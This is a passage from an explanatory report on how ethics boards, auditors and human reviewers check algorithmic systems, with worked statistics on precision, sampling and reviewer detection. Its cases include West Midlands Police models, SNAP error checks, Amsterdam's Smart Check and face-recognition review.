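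At the same meeting, the lab proposed to map networks of people involved in "county lines", the trade in which gangs exploit people, many of them children, to move drugs around the country. Members supported the aim but asked for major amendments. A child forced to carry drugs can be both a victim and an offender, and members worried that the police would end up treating exploited children as criminals, a risk that a check of the data fields or the error rate would not have revealed.

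Members often couldn't get a clear answer about how the force would use a model. In July 2021 they complained that it was "really hard" to judge a model's ethical impact without knowing this. A lab representative said in an interview that the lab had no control over what officers did with a finished tool. A police representative said the committee should put such questions to operational officers rather than data scientists. Oswald and colleagues were surprised that the lab might not know what its projects were for, since developers need that information to design a tool and to complete the legally required data protection assessment.

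Developers may also underestimate how a wrong prediction would affect someone. The NDAS team told the committee that an inaccurate forecast would lead to "misallocation of resources" and have minimal impact on individual rights. An interviewee from the lab and police group disagreed, saying that a wrong prediction interferes with private and family life when it brings the police to the door. This is surely right if officers visit the people the model flags. The team promised that a score would never be the only reason for an intervention, but a person picked out partly because of a wrong score would still be visited.

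### Why accuracy can mislead a board

In October 2022 the lab completed an evaluation of the offender model, which the force was still testing. It reported these results for September 2021 to April 2022:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.75 |
| Specificity | 0.93 |
| Precision | 0.38 |

The model was 92% accurate, but most of its flags were wrong. Accuracy is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that the model gets right. A board that heard only the accuracy figure would probably assume that a flagged person was very likely to commit a serious crime.

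The base rate of high-harm crime can be calculated from the other three measures. The model flagged 75% of the people who went on to commit such crime and 7% of everyone else, so it was about 10.7 times as likely to flag someone in the first group. Its precision was 38%, or 38 correct flags for every 62 wrong ones, a ratio of about 0.61. Dividing 0.61 by 10.7 gives 0.057, so about 57 people went on to commit high-harm crime for every 1,000 who did not, a base rate of roughly 5.4%.

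For 1,000 people, the results would look like this:

| | High-harm crime | No high-harm crime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 41 | 66 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 880 | 893 |
| Total | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

The published figures are rounded, so the true base rate could be from about 4.9% to 5.9%, but this makes little difference to the conclusion. The model is right about 921 people, but 880 of them are people who would not commit a high-harm crime and whom it did not flag. A program that flagged nobody would be right about 946 people, making it more accurate than the model but useless for identifying people who would commit such a crime.

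To avoid wrong flags, the lab built the model to be good at recognising people who would not move into the high-harm group, even if that meant missing some who would, according to West Midlands Police's *WMP DPIA Stage 1 Form* (2022). The committee praised this approach in April 2019. But even with high specificity, most flags can be wrong when the outcome is rare, as with the benefits office's fraud flags.

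Whether 38% is acceptable depends on what happens to the people who get a flag. It might be good enough for deciding whose file an officer reads first, but it would be very poor grounds for a home visit. Oswald and colleagues suggested that, if precision stayed this low, officers should perhaps use the model only to identify people who were unlikely to commit high-harm crimes. The figures offer some support for this, since the risk is 5.4% overall and about 1.5% among people without a flag. However, officers who used the model this way would miss about a quarter of the people who went on to commit such crimes.

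Precision had fallen since the lab first tested the model, while the other three measures had hardly changed. Precision can fall when fewer people go on to commit high-harm crime, because there are fewer right flags to find, and the lab noted that only a small number had done so in this period. A small drop in specificity can also lower precision a lot. If specificity were 96% instead of 93%, wrong flags would drop from 66 to 38 and precision would rise to about 52%. A board that sees three of the four measures hold steady could easily conclude that little has changed.

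The committee received the evaluation in November 2022. The minutes of that meeting, and the later minutes that Oswald and colleagues read, contain no comment from members on the fall in precision, though they are not a full transcript. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, the presenter did list "over classification" errors among the findings of a separate external evaluation. Members may therefore have known that the tool flagged too many people without knowing that nearly two out of three flags were wrong.

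The committee had already asked for a better way to present errors. In spring 2020 it reviewed another NDAS model, which searched police records for cases of modern slavery. One member understood from the briefing that the model would correctly identify 60 out of 100 slavery cases. The NDAS team replied that the 60.6% figure was recall, or sensitivity, and that the model missed 17.02% of slavery cases. But the member had understood the figure correctly. If the model found 60.6% of the cases, it missed 39.4% of them, so the 17.02% must be a share of some larger total.

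After this exchange, published in West Midlands Police's *Ethics Committee* (2020), the committee recommended that developers state how many people are in the data, how many the model would pick out, how many of those would be wrong, and how many true cases it would miss. For the offender model, the data would include 1,000 people, and the model would pick out 107, be wrong about 66 of them, and miss 13 true cases. A committee given these figures would almost certainly ask about the 66 people wrongly picked out.

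A board that overlooks an important number can still help by insisting that someone produce it. West Midlands Police's *Internal RFSDi IOM Evaluation* (2022) records that the lab carried out its evaluation on the committee's recommendation. The lab then rebuilt the model, and the first results showed much better precision. The force later left the predictive model out of the dashboard it planned in 2024, which it designed partly in response to the 2022 reviews. The offender model is also missing from a list of four predictive models in use that West Midlands Police released in December 2025.

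At another force, outsiders had to do this checking. Liberty Investigates' *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* reports that police disclosed more than 36,000 performance scores for the force's models to the magazine WIRED. An independent analyst found that some of the scores appeared to show "genuinely poor predictive performance".

### A coding error in the violence model

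The committee's best-known success also shows most clearly what it could not see. In 2019 the NDAS team reported that its violence model had a precision of 54% in the West Midlands and 74% in West Yorkshire. Oswald and colleagues refer to the model's "low accuracy scores", but according to the briefing note, the 54% was the share of flagged people who went on to commit serious violence. The team had tested the model properly in at least one respect, by training it on data from before 2014 and checking its predictions against data from 2015 and 2016.

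Committee members repeatedly objected that 54% was not good enough. At that rate, 46 of every 100 people flagged as future attackers would be flagged wrongly. An interviewee from the lab and police group told Oswald and colleagues that the project was shelved "partly as a result" of these objections.

The code turned out to contain an error, and the real figure was far lower. The corrected model was right less than 20% of the time, according to Futurism, a technology news site summarising a report in WIRED. If that figure is the model's precision, more than 80 of every 100 flags were wrong.

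The project team found the error, not the committee, and a committee member congratulated the team on having evaluated its own work. Members had seen only a description of the model and a set of results produced by the faulty code. An internal evaluator who was not part of the project had also reviewed the method and the results before the committee saw them. The evaluator recommended changes to the training data, other types of model and a better choice of fields, but the recommendations that reached the committee did not mention a fault in the code.

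It is hard to say how much the committee's objections affected the outcome. One member recalled that the committee had asked NDAS to cancel the project. But in the advice published in May 2020, after the error came to light, the committee asked only for more information and for the team to consider whether police data could support predictions of violence at all. NDAS was by then looking for a different way to define the problem, and in November 2021 the National Data Analytics Solution (2022) described the violence project as paused. NDAS would probably have dropped the model anyway, because it was wrong four times out of five. But the members were right to object given the figures they had, and if the team had found the error later, their objections could have kept a bad model out of use in the meantime.

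A rough check might have made the members suspicious of the 54% itself. First serious offences with a gun or knife are rare, even among people known to the police. If 1% of the people in the data were later charged with one (an invented figure), a model with 54% precision would have to be about 116 times as likely to flag one of those people as to flag anyone else. The ratio for the offender model, which predicted a more common outcome, was about 11. A ratio of 116 is possible if a model flags only a few extreme cases, but it is high enough that a board should ask someone to check the calculation.

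Someone with access to the data and code has to do the check. An outside analyst could recalculate the results from the original records, or run the program on invented records for which the right answers are known. NDAS planned an independent evaluation before any large-scale launch. A board cannot replace such a test by reading more carefully, but it can refuse to recommend a system until someone has done one.

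### What happened after the committee gave its advice

Several members told Oswald and colleagues that they rarely saw a project again once it was in use. Updates came irregularly or when the committee asked, and no rule required a project to return. One member admitted there was a "tiny chance" that projects that seemed stalled were going ahead without the committee's knowledge. Oswald had made a similar point in 2022, when the committee had not yet been able to assess any tool in live use and had no power to start an investigation itself. A committee in this position cannot find out whether the facts it relied on have changed or the model has drifted.

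No one kept a systematic public record of whether the force followed the committee's advice on each project. The committee had a tracker, but interviewees considered it inadequate. One member said they hoped the committee was making a real difference but could not see it. Oswald and colleagues recommended publishing how the advice affected each project and agreeing on what would bring a live project back to the committee.

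The committee has since become the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. The most concrete example in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* is a chatbot that answers calls to 101, the police non-emergency number. After panel members raised concerns, the force began telling callers that they were not speaking to a real person, and callers can now bypass the chatbot to reach one. These changes are useful, but the panel was describing its own achievements and gave no figures on how well the chatbot handles calls.

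The panel also reviewed a model that estimates whether people involved in stalking or harassment will go on to commit, or suffer, a high-harm crime. Members worried that it could produce many false positives and false negatives, and asked the lab to bring it back after more work. By December 2025 the force listed the model as in use. The list does not show whether the panel reviewed it again before it was put into use, or what its precision was.

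Asking about planned use also has limits, because a board may be told only the rules. On 17 September 2025 a panel member asked how the force would manage staff access to Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, and whether officers would get training. An assistant chief constable replied that the force had written a policy on who could use it and for what, and was still working out what training was needed. The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, reported that about a month later staff used Copilot while preparing an intelligence report that the force relied on to justify banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a football match in Birmingham. The intelligence report cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Senior officers told MPs that AI was not to blame, but the chief constable later apologised and confirmed that the error came from Copilot.

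## What sampling and monitoring can find once a system is in use

Once a system is in use, staff can check its decisions by rereading a sample of files or by tracking overall figures, such as the share of claims refused each month. Rereading a file can show exactly what went wrong in that case, but the sample may be too small to include any mistakes. The overall figures cover every case, but staff can rarely tell from them why a number has changed.

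### How many files to read

Suppose a share p of all decisions is wrong and a reviewer picks n decisions at random from a large number. Each has a probability of 1 − p of being right, so the probability that all n are right is (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one is wrong is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The chance that a sample of n files contains no errors is (1 − p)^n, where p is the error rate. If 1 decision in 200 is wrong, p is 0.005, and a sample of 50 files has only a 22% chance of containing an error. For a 95% chance, (1 − p)^n must equal 0.05, so n is ln 0.05 / ln 0.995, or about 600 files.

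Reviewers also overlook some of the errors in the files they read. If they notice 60% of the errors, they spot one in 0.3% of files instead of 0.5%, and need to read about 1,000 files for the same 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Files read | Chance that the sample contains an error | Chance that reviewers notice one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 14% |
| 200 | 63% | 45% |
| 600 | 95% | 84% |
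| 1,000 | 99% | 95% |

A sample of 50 decisions with no errors is weak evidence that a system works. Even if almost 6% of all its decisions were wrong, there would be a 5% chance of finding no errors in the sample. Measuring the error rate takes more files than finding one error. An office that finds 3 errors in 600 files would estimate a rate of 0.5%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.5%.

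Errors that affect a small group are harder to find. If a group makes up 5% of cases, a random sample of 600 files will include about 30 of its members. If 1 in 200 decisions about them is wrong, those 30 files have a 14% chance of containing an error. The office would have to read about 12,000 random files to get 600 from the group, or 20,000 to have the same chance of finding an error if reviewers notice only 60% of them. Drawing 600 files directly from the group would take much less reading, but the office can do that only if it records who belongs to the group.

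Comparing error rates between two groups takes even more work. Suppose 2% of decisions about one group are wrong, against 0.5% for everyone else. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, the office would need to review about 860 files from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, even if reviewers caught every error.

Auditors call the chance of missing something important detection risk. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) says that sampling under EU rules for auditing large online platforms is meant to minimise this risk. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations in its *Human review* guidance to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance for error. It doesn't set these numbers, so an organisation could follow the guidance and still choose a sample of 50.

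### Ways of choosing the files

Reviewers don't have to choose files at random, but the choice determines what they can learn.

| Files chosen | What the results estimate | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| At random | The error rate in all decisions | Rare errors, unless the sample is large |
| By predicted risk | The error rate in high-risk cases | Errors in cases with a low risk score |
| By the model's low confidence | The error rate where the model was unsure | Errors the model made with confidence |
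| With planted errors | The share of such errors that reviewers notice | How many real errors there are |

SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food, has an unusually thorough system of random checks. According to USDA, the agriculture department that runs the programme, each state takes two random samples a month, one of households that receive benefits and one of households whose benefits it has refused, suspended or ended. Federal staff then re-review some of these cases. For households on benefits, state auditors re-examine the file, interview the household and collect new information, according to *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026).

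The second sample matters because a state can reduce wrong payments by refusing more people. A state that turned away every eligible household would look bad only in the figures on refusals, as FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger group, points out. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* gives refusal error rates for fiscal year 2024 of 18% in Idaho and 82% in Georgia. But auditors count even a correct refusal as an error if the notice to the household was unclear, according to the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report*, so Georgia's figure does not mean that 82% of its refusals were wrong.

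Reviewers find more errors per hour when they choose files by predicted risk, but the error rate in those files is a poor guide to the rate in the rest. To estimate its model's sensitivity, the example benefits office also has to sample the 9,350 unflagged claims, 40 of which are fraudulent. If staff read 200 of the unflagged claims, they will most likely find zero, one or two fraudulent ones. Scaled up to all the unflagged claims, those results would give a sensitivity of 100%, 77% or 63%. The true figure is 80%, and a sample of 200 is too small to estimate it reliably.

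### Letting the model's confidence decide

An organisation can also send reviewers the outputs with the lowest confidence scores. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested how much this approach depends on the model's setup. Eight configurations of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, sorted 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics. The configurations differed in, for example, whether the prompt included examples or told the model to reason first. Each output's score came from the probability the model gave to a topic code, and a hypothetical rule sent every output with a score below 0.99 to a human reviewer.

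The configurations were about equally accurate, matching the topics chosen by human coders for 68.2% to 70.3% of questions. But the same rule flagged anywhere from 0.9% to 41.0% of outputs. Yorke's default setup and the one with step-by-step reasoning show the contrast:

| | Default setup | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all outputs | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Share flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
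| Accuracy of unflagged outputs | 83.6% | 68.7% |

These percentages imply that the default setup got about 365 labels wrong and that reviewers would have missed about 126 of them. With a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, reviewers would have missed about 372 of 378 wrong labels. An organisation that changed its prompt could lose nearly all of its human review without changing the rule or noticing any drop in accuracy.

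The experiment has a serious limitation. When the model reasons before it answers, the score may come from a point in the text before the final answer, so it may not measure confidence in that answer. The results therefore don't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. A real office could make the same technical mistake, though, and would then have the same gap in its reviews. Yorke also tested only one rather old model on one task, with no reviewers taking part. "Wrong" means only that the model disagreed with the human coders, who can be wrong themselves.

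Reviewing only the questions on which the eight configurations disagree would miss 191 questions that all eight labelled the same way but the human coders labelled differently. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight agreed, the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, though no label had changed. A board that receives an accuracy figure should therefore ask which cases the analysts left out.

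Auditors may also struggle to reproduce a past decision. Yorke ran the default setup five times without changing anything, and 5.4% of questions got a different label at least once. An organisation that wants to audit such a system has to store the original output, because running the case again may produce a different one.

### Planted errors

Managers can measure what share of errors reviewers notice by planting known errors in their work. They can't measure this from ordinary files, because nobody knows how many errors those contain. Airports routinely do this with software that adds images of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer spots them. Under EU rules, officers who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*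 (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), officers at a European airport found 88% of the planted threats.

Officers who find 88% of the weapons in fake test images may not find 88% of real ones. When 51 officers rated 600 of the test images, their ratings indicated that 34% looked unrealistic in some way. For example, a gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. An officer who learns to recognise fakes will score well on the test without getting any better at finding real weapons.

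Planted errors can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. People tend to miss things that rarely occur. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in only 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding extra trials that always contained a T made the students better at finding it in the ordinary ones. When there were two possible targets, the students improved mainly on the one that appeared more often in the extra trials. An office that plants wrong addresses may therefore make its staff better at noticing wrong addresses but not much better at noticing missing payslips.

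The choice of planted errors matters for automated checkers too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes would have overstated how well these systems find errors. Litvak also did not measure false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence might have scored well.

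*To Err Is Human* (2025) studied an AI tool that looks for mistakes in research papers. The researchers checked 316 problems the tool had reported to see what share were real mistakes, and planted 90 mistakes to see what share it found. A benefits office can combine these checks to estimate how many errors its files contain. If reviewers find 6 genuine errors in 1,000 files and notice 60% of planted ones, the files probably contained about 10 genuine errors, provided that the planted errors were as hard to notice as the real ones.

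### What AI flags and ordinary checks find in SNAP claims

From October 2027, US states whose SNAP payment error rate is 6% or more are due to pay part of the benefit costs. Many therefore want to catch mistakes before they pay out benefits. Chohlas-Wood simulated two ways of choosing what to check. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and a reviewer searches the riskiest ones for errors of any kind. In the second, a generative AI system reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip.

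The AI system is imaginary. Chohlas-Wood took real errors from the random checks in fiscal year 2024 and assumed how many of them each method would correct:

| | AI flags | Ordinary check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors it can find | Those visible in the file | All |
| Chance of finding one | 80% | 50%, including correction |
| Chance that the reviewer then corrects it | 80% | Included above |
| Reviewer's time | 5 minutes per flag | 10 minutes per part of the file |

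20% of the AI flags were false. Multiplying the two AI figures gives 64%, the share of visible errors corrected because of the flags. The flags don't lead to the correction of any hidden errors, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned, while an ordinary check corrects half of each kind.

Of the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) that started at 6% or above, AI flags alone brought 19 below 6%, and ordinary checks guided by risk scores brought down 25. A combination, in which reviewers first handled the flags and then searched unflagged cases, brought down 26. Where both the combination and the risk-based checks got below 6%, the risk-based checks typically cost about seven times as much. The flags alone were enough in California, but in Massachusetts reviewers ran out of visible errors to correct while the state was still above 6%.

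The number for AI flags depends heavily on which errors count as visible. It fell to 14 when Chohlas-Wood narrowed the list and rose to all 27 when the list included unreported income. The combination also missed errors, because a reviewer who had dealt with the flags in a file did not search it for anything else. This was one reason the District of Columbia fell just short of the target.

The assumption about ordinary checks is probably too optimistic. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a file sees much the same documents as the AI, so it is unclear how they would find an undisclosed job half the time. The SNAP auditors who originally found those errors had interviewed the households again. Chohlas-Wood tested higher success rates for ordinary checks but not lower ones. If reviewers rarely find hidden errors, fewer states would reach the target with any of the three methods. The simulation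 also covers only payments to eligible households, so it cannot show whether more checking would lead to more wrongful refusals.

### Watching the totals

Monitoring totals takes less work than reading files and can reveal a sudden fault within days. The example office flags 6.5% of claims. If it receives 10,000 claims a month and the share flagged rises to 7.5%, the change is about four times the normal random variation, and someone should investigate. For a group with only 500 claims a month, the same rise would be well within normal variation.

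The total may change because, for example, more people are committing fraud, a new form has confused honest claimants, or a data feed has broken. The model may also have drifted, meaning that a change in the data, the population or the way staff use it has altered its performance. A steady total can also be misleading, because a model may still flag 6.5% of claims while flagging more honest claimants and missing more frauds.

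An office can monitor gaps between groups fairly easily if it knows who belongs to each group. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that a firm can compare how often its model selects people from different groups without knowing whether the decisions were right. Because the comparison doesn't take into account whether the decisions were right, it can't show whether a gap is justified.

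The ICO also asks organisations to log each override and the reason for it. A low override rate is hard to interpret alone, because it can mean that the model is usually right or that staff have stopped questioning it. It is more useful when compared with the model's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In the example office that share is only about 25%, so caseworkers should be paying roughly 75% of flagged claims. If they pay only 30%, they are almost certainly refusing many honest people. The logged reasons can help explain the model's errors, for instance if staff keep writing that the address data are out of date.

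### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, sometimes only after years, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court can see whether a defendant it released committed another crime, but not what a defendant it kept in jail would have done.

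Judging a model only by the people it accepted can make it look fairer than it is. Suppose a lender approves applicants from two groups, and 95% of the approved people in each group repay. The model would seem to treat the groups equally even if 80% of the people it refused in one group would have repaid, compared with 40% in the other. The lender's records would not show this difference. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* cites research on lending which found that tests on approved applicants misrepresent a model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

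Retraining can preserve a model's mistake. If the model wrongly predicts that one type of applicant will default and the lender refuses them all, the new data will contain no such applicant who repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a simple case in which the lender sees outcomes for only one type of applicant, all of them good, and so never gets the evidence that could correct its view of the others.

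One response is to estimate the missing outcomes with a second model, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) does to measure gaps between groups. These estimates are reliable only if refused people would behave like accepted people with similar records. A lender can get better evidence by approving a small random share of the people it would normally refuse, though it will lose money on some of them. Courts could hardly do the same with dangerous defendants.

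Benefits offices are in a better position, because whether someone met the rules on a certain date is usually a question of fact. Auditors can check this by reopening a random sample of refusals, as they do in SNAP. Appeals also reveal some wrong refusals, but only those that claimants contest.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that independent evaluations of systems that public bodies use are fairly rare. Amsterdam is an exception because it gave journalists the code and test results for Smart Check, a model meant to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed them and published its methods. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the full story.

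The city started designing the model in 2019. Caseworkers were sending suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people at home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share of them justified. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged those above 0.56. The designers left out gender and nationality and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the government's public entry on the system, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate, and a third would decide.

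The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so the model could have picked up any prejudice among past investigators.

#### The welfare recipients' council

In late 2021 the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory board of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others. After further meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat facts such as year of birth as signs of fraud. It thought using so much personal data was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city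 using algorithms on residents without transparency or democratic control.

The team removed age and some other fields but carried on. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree. But removing fields could address only the first objection. Whether a 3% fraud rate justifies scoring every applicant is a question about what the city owes its residents, and the council was at least as qualified as the data scientists to judge it.

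#### Bias tests before the pilot

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was a sound design, because it exposed the model's mistakes before they could hurt anyone. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
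|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and on Dutch applicants by the last. When groups differ in the share of applications that need investigating, an imperfect model generally can't treat them equally on all these measures at once. The city chose the second measure, reasoning that needless investigations should fall evenly across groups.

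On that measure the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they tended to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the team changed how much weight each past case had in training. It gave less weight to cases of non-Western applicants who had needed investigating and more to cases of those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and the city went ahead with a pilot.

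Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate advising the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole did not guarantee equal treatment of subgroups such as migrant women. Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had missed this because it never tested for parenthood.

#### The pilot and the decision to stop

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, though accounts differ on the dates. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. City councillors learned of the pilot only in March of that year. It may have lacked a proper comparison. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the model with the caseworkers.

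According to Lighthouse Reports, the model led to more investigations and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. According to a more favorable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive.

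Lighthouse Reports deserves more weight on performance because it published its figures, although the city ran the calculations itself and could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. On bias, "inconclusive" may be right. For example, if half the 1,600 applicants had been women and the model had wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, the gap would have been 22%. A gap at least that large would occur by chance in almost one pilot out of five even if the model treated both sexes alike. The pilot was probably too small to prove discrimination and certainly too small to rule it out.

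The number of investigations would have been easier to fix, because the team could have reduced it by raising the threshold. De Koning wanted about another 12 months of testing. But the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, and more testing would have meant more needless investigations of real people. In November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it, and the city council agreed in April 2024.

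The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The Participation Council's advice had changed the model, but its call to stop had no effect until the pilot produced figures that a politician would have had to defend. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than the caseworkers.

Amsterdam went back to letting caseworkers choose whom to investigate, even though it had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

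## How well people detect a system's errors

Planted errors can show how often reviewers notice wrong outputs, but not how often they reject right ones. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, combines both rates into a single measure of how well reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones.

### True and false matches in face recognition

Face recognition software compares two photographs, scores how similar they are and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. At a border or in a police investigation, an employee may then check whether the photographs show the same person. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how well people do this.

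The 801 volunteers had no training in comparing faces. Each looked at 12 pairs of photographs, selected with one of four commercial algorithms. Nine pairs showed different people with very similar faces, and three showed the same person twice. The volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same, and the researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different".

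The false matches came from three security settings. At the loosest, the algorithm wrongly matches between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people, and at the strictest, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest setting and 21% of those from the strictest. They recognised only 67% of the true matches.

In signal detection theory, each pair gives the reviewer an impression of similarity. True matches look more alike on average, but impressions vary, so the two sets of impressions form overlapping bell curves. The reviewer answers "same person" when the impression is stronger than some cutoff. Discriminability, or d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

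d′ = z(share of true matches accepted) − z(share of false matches accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the loosest setting, z(67%) is 0.44 and z(8.5%) is −1.37, and the difference between them gives a d′ of 1.81. For the strictest setting, d′ is 1.24. A reviewer who favours neither answer would be right about 82% of the time with a d′ of 1.81, 73% with 1.24, and 50% with zero.

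Reviewers can move their cutoff, but this only trades one type of mistake for another. The volunteers leaned towards answering "different", which is partly why they rejected a third of the true matches. If they had relaxed their cutoff enough to accept 90% of true matches, they would also have accepted about 52% of the false ones, given their d′ of 1.24.

Suppose the software reports 1,000 matches at the strictest setting and one is false. At the rates in the study, reviewers would have about an 80% chance of catching the error, but they would also reject about 330 true matches. About one rejection in 420 would be right, so staff would have to recheck hundreds of correctly matched travellers or suspects, for example by fingerprint, to find one error.

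Reviewers would probably do better than this in ordinary work. The researchers chose hard pairs, taking the highest-scoring false matches at each setting and the true matches with the lowest scores above the strictest setting. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged reviewers to answer "different". Trained examiners would probably make fewer mistakes. But all the photographs were of passport quality, and reviewers did not see the algorithm's verdict, which might have swayed them.

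False matches at strict settings are harder to spot because the faces are more alike. Reviewers' detection rate fell from about 92% to 79%, so the share of false matches they accepted more than doubled. Edakoth and colleagues incorrectly write that detection "dropped by more than half". A strict setting is still much safer overall. In a million comparisons of different people, a threshold that lets through 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with the study's error rates would accept almost 90 of them. At 1 in 100,000, there would be 10 false matches, and reviewers would accept about two.

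How well people detected errors also depended on the algorithm. At the strictest setting, d′ ranged from 1.06 to 1.44, although the four algorithms were about equally accurate. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers consider how well people can catch each algorithm's errors. This is a good idea, but the study used only three false pairs per algorithm at each setting, so the ranking could easily change with other faces.

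### When reviewers see the system's answer

Most case reviewers see the system's output, which makes automation bias possible. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that this bias can cause: errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. People can also ignore good advice, often after seeing the system make a mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

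Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers defer more to a machine than to a colleague. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise, a list marking its five answers right or wrong, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly told teachers that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system. In the harsh version, four answers were right and the student deserved 8. In the lenient version, one was right and the student deserved 2. Teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

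| Average distance from the fair mark | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh suggestion (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient suggestion (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the suggestion was harsh, the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The raw averages differed by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the suggestion was lenient, the label had no significant effect.

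The suggested mark itself caused more error than the label. A teacher who counted the right answers would have been 0 points off, and one who accepted the suggestion unchanged would have been 3 points off. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark were 1.4 points off on average, even though the list made the fair mark easy to work out. A second human opinion can therefore have much the same problem if the second person sees the first person's answer.

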